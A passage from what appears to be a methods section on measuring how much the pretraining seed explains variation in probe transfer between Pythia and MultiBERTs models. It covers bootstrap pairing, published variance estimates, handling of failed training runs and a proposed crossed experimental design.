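When a draw includes the same seed more than once, that seed gets paired with itself. These pairs must be excluded, because testing a probe on its own model doesn't measure transfer and would raise the average. This removes nine of a draw's 90 pairs on average. The remaining pairs count as often as they occur, so if a draw contains seed 3 once and seed 7 twice, the transfer from 3 to 7 counts twice. Each draw also includes a selection of test reviews, which all pairs share, and any repeated probes are averaged within each pair.

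Comparisons of raw and aligned transfer between the same seeds are paired, as are comparisons of two checkpoints of the same ten runs. Comparisons between the 70M and 160M models are unpaired. With only ten seeds, bootstrap intervals will be somewhat too narrow, because the bootstrap understates the variance of a simple average of ten values by a tenth.

### Published numbers on the seed's share

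The best published figure comes from the same gender-bias study. Sellam and colleagues averaged the five classifiers for each seed, and the averages had a mean of 0.45 and a spread of ±0.11. To estimate the spread if pretraining did not matter, they also averaged groups of five classifiers drawn from the whole collection regardless of seed. Those averages had a spread of only ±0.05.

If these spreads are standard deviations, the variance is 4.8 times as large when the classifiers are grouped by seed. The ratio would be 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference and 5 if classifiers from the same seed agreed exactly, so the seed's share of the variance is (4.8 − 1)/4, or about 96%. Because both spreads are rounded, the share could be as low as 66%. The researchers then trained 25 more classifiers on each of five seeds. Seed 1 still differed from the rest, but the other four were closer together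 than they had been with the first five classifiers, so some of the original differences between seeds were probably noise.

The pretraining seed accounts for a much smaller share of the variation in individual predictions. Sellam and colleagues also fine-tuned each MultiBERTs model several times, adjusting all its weights for a new task, and counted how often two fine-tuned models disagreed. On film-review sentiment, two models from the same pretraining seed disagreed on 2.9% of examples, and two from different seeds on 4.4%. The pretraining seed therefore accounts for about a third of the disagreement, and the randomness of fine-tuning for the rest. When there are two possible answers, this is also the seed's share of the variance in a single prediction.

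The share was about the same, 35%, on test sentences written so that simple shortcuts fail, but the total disagreement was four times as large. Accuracy on those sentences varied by nearly 20 points between pretraining seeds. The bias score may give a higher share because it combines many predictions, so errors on individual examples cancel while the seed's consistent effects remain. Transfer accuracy also averages over many reviews, so the higher share is more relevant to it, though bias scores and accuracies may behave differently.

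Both figures come from classifiers retrained on each model. They measure how much models differ in what a classifier can read from them, which is only part of the target effect. They cannot bound the source effect or the pair effect, because the researchers never tested a probe from one seed on another seed's model.

Studies that do transfer probes have not varied the pretraining seed. Chen and colleagues used one model of each size. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested probe transfer with Pythia models of 70M, 160M and 410M parameters and averaged its results over five seeds (42, 137, 256, 314 and 999). The PolyPythias runs are numbered 0 to 9, so those five seeds presumably control the experiment's own random choices. Averaging over them reduces the estimation error but does not measure the effect of the pretraining seed.

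Even a good estimate from PolyPythias would apply only to models trained with the same recipe. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that most models have no public versions trained from other seeds, and that the released models are not a representative sample of possible models.

### Failed runs

The two 410M runs with loss spikes (seeds 3 and 4) show that two failed runs in ten can dominate a variance estimate. Van der Wal and colleagues standardised the ten final accuracies at each model size on four benchmarks and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the mean. Only these two of the fifty runs were flagged.

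This rule can easily miss failures that come in pairs, because the failed runs inflate the standard deviation it uses. Among ten runs, two that fail equally badly can never be more than two standard deviations below the mean, however low they score. Seeds 3 and 4 must therefore have crossed the line on different benchmarks. Measuring distance from the median, in units that a few extreme values cannot inflate, would avoid the problem.

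The size of the effect can be estimated from a regression in which van der Wal and colleagues predicted each 410M run's average standardised accuracy from its training history. The regression gives values between 0.29 and 0.49 for eight runs, −0.57 for seed 3 and −2.80 for seed 4. The paper calls these values coefficients, but they are probably the predicted scores, because they sum to zero and vary almost exactly as much as the real scores. Their variance is 1.07 over all ten runs and 0.0045 over the eight normal ones, a ratio of about 240. The ratio for the actual scores may be lower, because the regression smooths over some real differences between the eight, but the fit is so close (R² = 0.99) that the ratio must still be above 20.

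In the invented transfer case, suppose two of the ten seeds are 20 points worse as targets than the other eight, whose effects still have a variance of 9. The estimated target variance rises from 9 to about 78, and the seed's share from 80% to 96%. The average transfer accuracy falls by 4 points, and its standard error grows from 1.17 to about 2.9.

A researcher should include the failed runs when asking how a newly trained model might behave, since training does sometimes fail, and exclude them when asking how much healthy models differ. Excluding them removes 34 of the 90 pairs. Two failures in fifty runs are compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 14%, so the suite provides little evidence about how often training fails. The safest choice is to report both results, with an exclusion rule based on the training loss and fixed before anyone looks at the transfer scores.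 The rule should also exclude a failed run's early checkpoints, because van der Wal and colleagues found that the weights of both failed runs had begun to develop abnormally long before their accuracy fell.

Failures can also look different from one task to another. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested 410M seeds 1 to 5 on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". It tried to map each model's activations onto the variables of a simple algorithm for the task. One seed never learned the task. Another learned it, but the researchers found no working map, which they attribute mainly to poor training of the map. These two may be seeds 3 and 4, and if so, calling both outliers would hide the fact that only one failed to learn the task.

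### A crossed design

To measure the seed's share at different points in training and for different concepts, a researcher would test every combination of seed, checkpoint, concept and probe. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applied a simpler version of this design to agents trained in small grid worlds. It trained 30 seeds of each of two architectures and divided the variation in their scores among the seed, the map the agent had to cross, the interaction between seed and map, and the noise from repeating an evaluation. It computed intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the seeds. In a probe study, concepts would replace maps, and each seed would be both a source and a target for probe transfer.

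The public 160M checkpoints would support the following design:

| Factor | Levels | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 10, each as source and as target | source, target and pair effects |
| Checkpoint | steps 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 143,000 | whether those effects shrink during training |
| Concept | 5, such as sentiment, topic and parts of speech | whether the same seeds are unusual for every concept |
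| Probe resample | 5 new draws of training and test examples | estimation error |
| Coordinates | raw, and aligned by a rotation | different locations from different content |

This requires 1,500 probes, fewer than the 2,610 that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained on MultiBERTs and EarlyBERTs. It also requires 1,350 fitted rotations, one for each of the 45 pairs of seeds at each of the six checkpoints in each of the five resamples. The same rotation works in both directions, but the text used to fit it should change with each resample, or errors in the fit will count as pair effects. Together the probes and rotations yield 27,000 transfer scores. The researcher should subtract from each score the accuracy of a probe retrained on the target.

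Testing the probes across checkpoints of the same run would measure drift on the same scale as the difference between seeds. Six checkpoints give 30 ordered pairs per run, so the same probes would produce another 7,500 scores in raw coordinates. If a probe lost 10 points between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run and 5 points between two aligned seeds at step 143,000, that would show that the concept's direction changed more between those checkpoints than between those seeds.

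Raw and aligned scores need separate analyses. If raw transfer averages 50% and aligned transfer 85%, pooling them adds about 306 squared points to a total variance of 20, so most of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the two methods. The variance is also structured differently in the two sets. If seeds differ by a random rotation, no seed is consistently a good source or target in raw coordinates, and almost all the real variation comes from the particular pairing. If the probes are differences of means, the transfers from a to b and from b to a also depend on the same cosine, so the 90 raw scores would behave like about 45 independent ones. After alignment, consistent source and target effects can emerge, and the effective number of independent scores may fall to about the 14 or 15 in the invented case.

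By the same variance formula, training five probes per pair instead of one would lower the standard error in the invented case only from 1.17 to 1.16 points, because estimation error contributes little to the mean. Repeated probes are still necessary to measure the estimation error. Using twenty seeds instead of ten would lower the standard error to 0.82, but PolyPythias has no more ordinary seeds. Using the 25 final MultiBERTs models would lower it to 0.73, but would mean giving up the intermediate checkpoints.

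It is harder to split the seed's share further into the effects of starting weights and data order, because the special 160M runs provide only four models for each. A variance estimated from four models has a 95% interval from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. These runs could show that one effect is far larger than the other, but they could not give a precise share for either.
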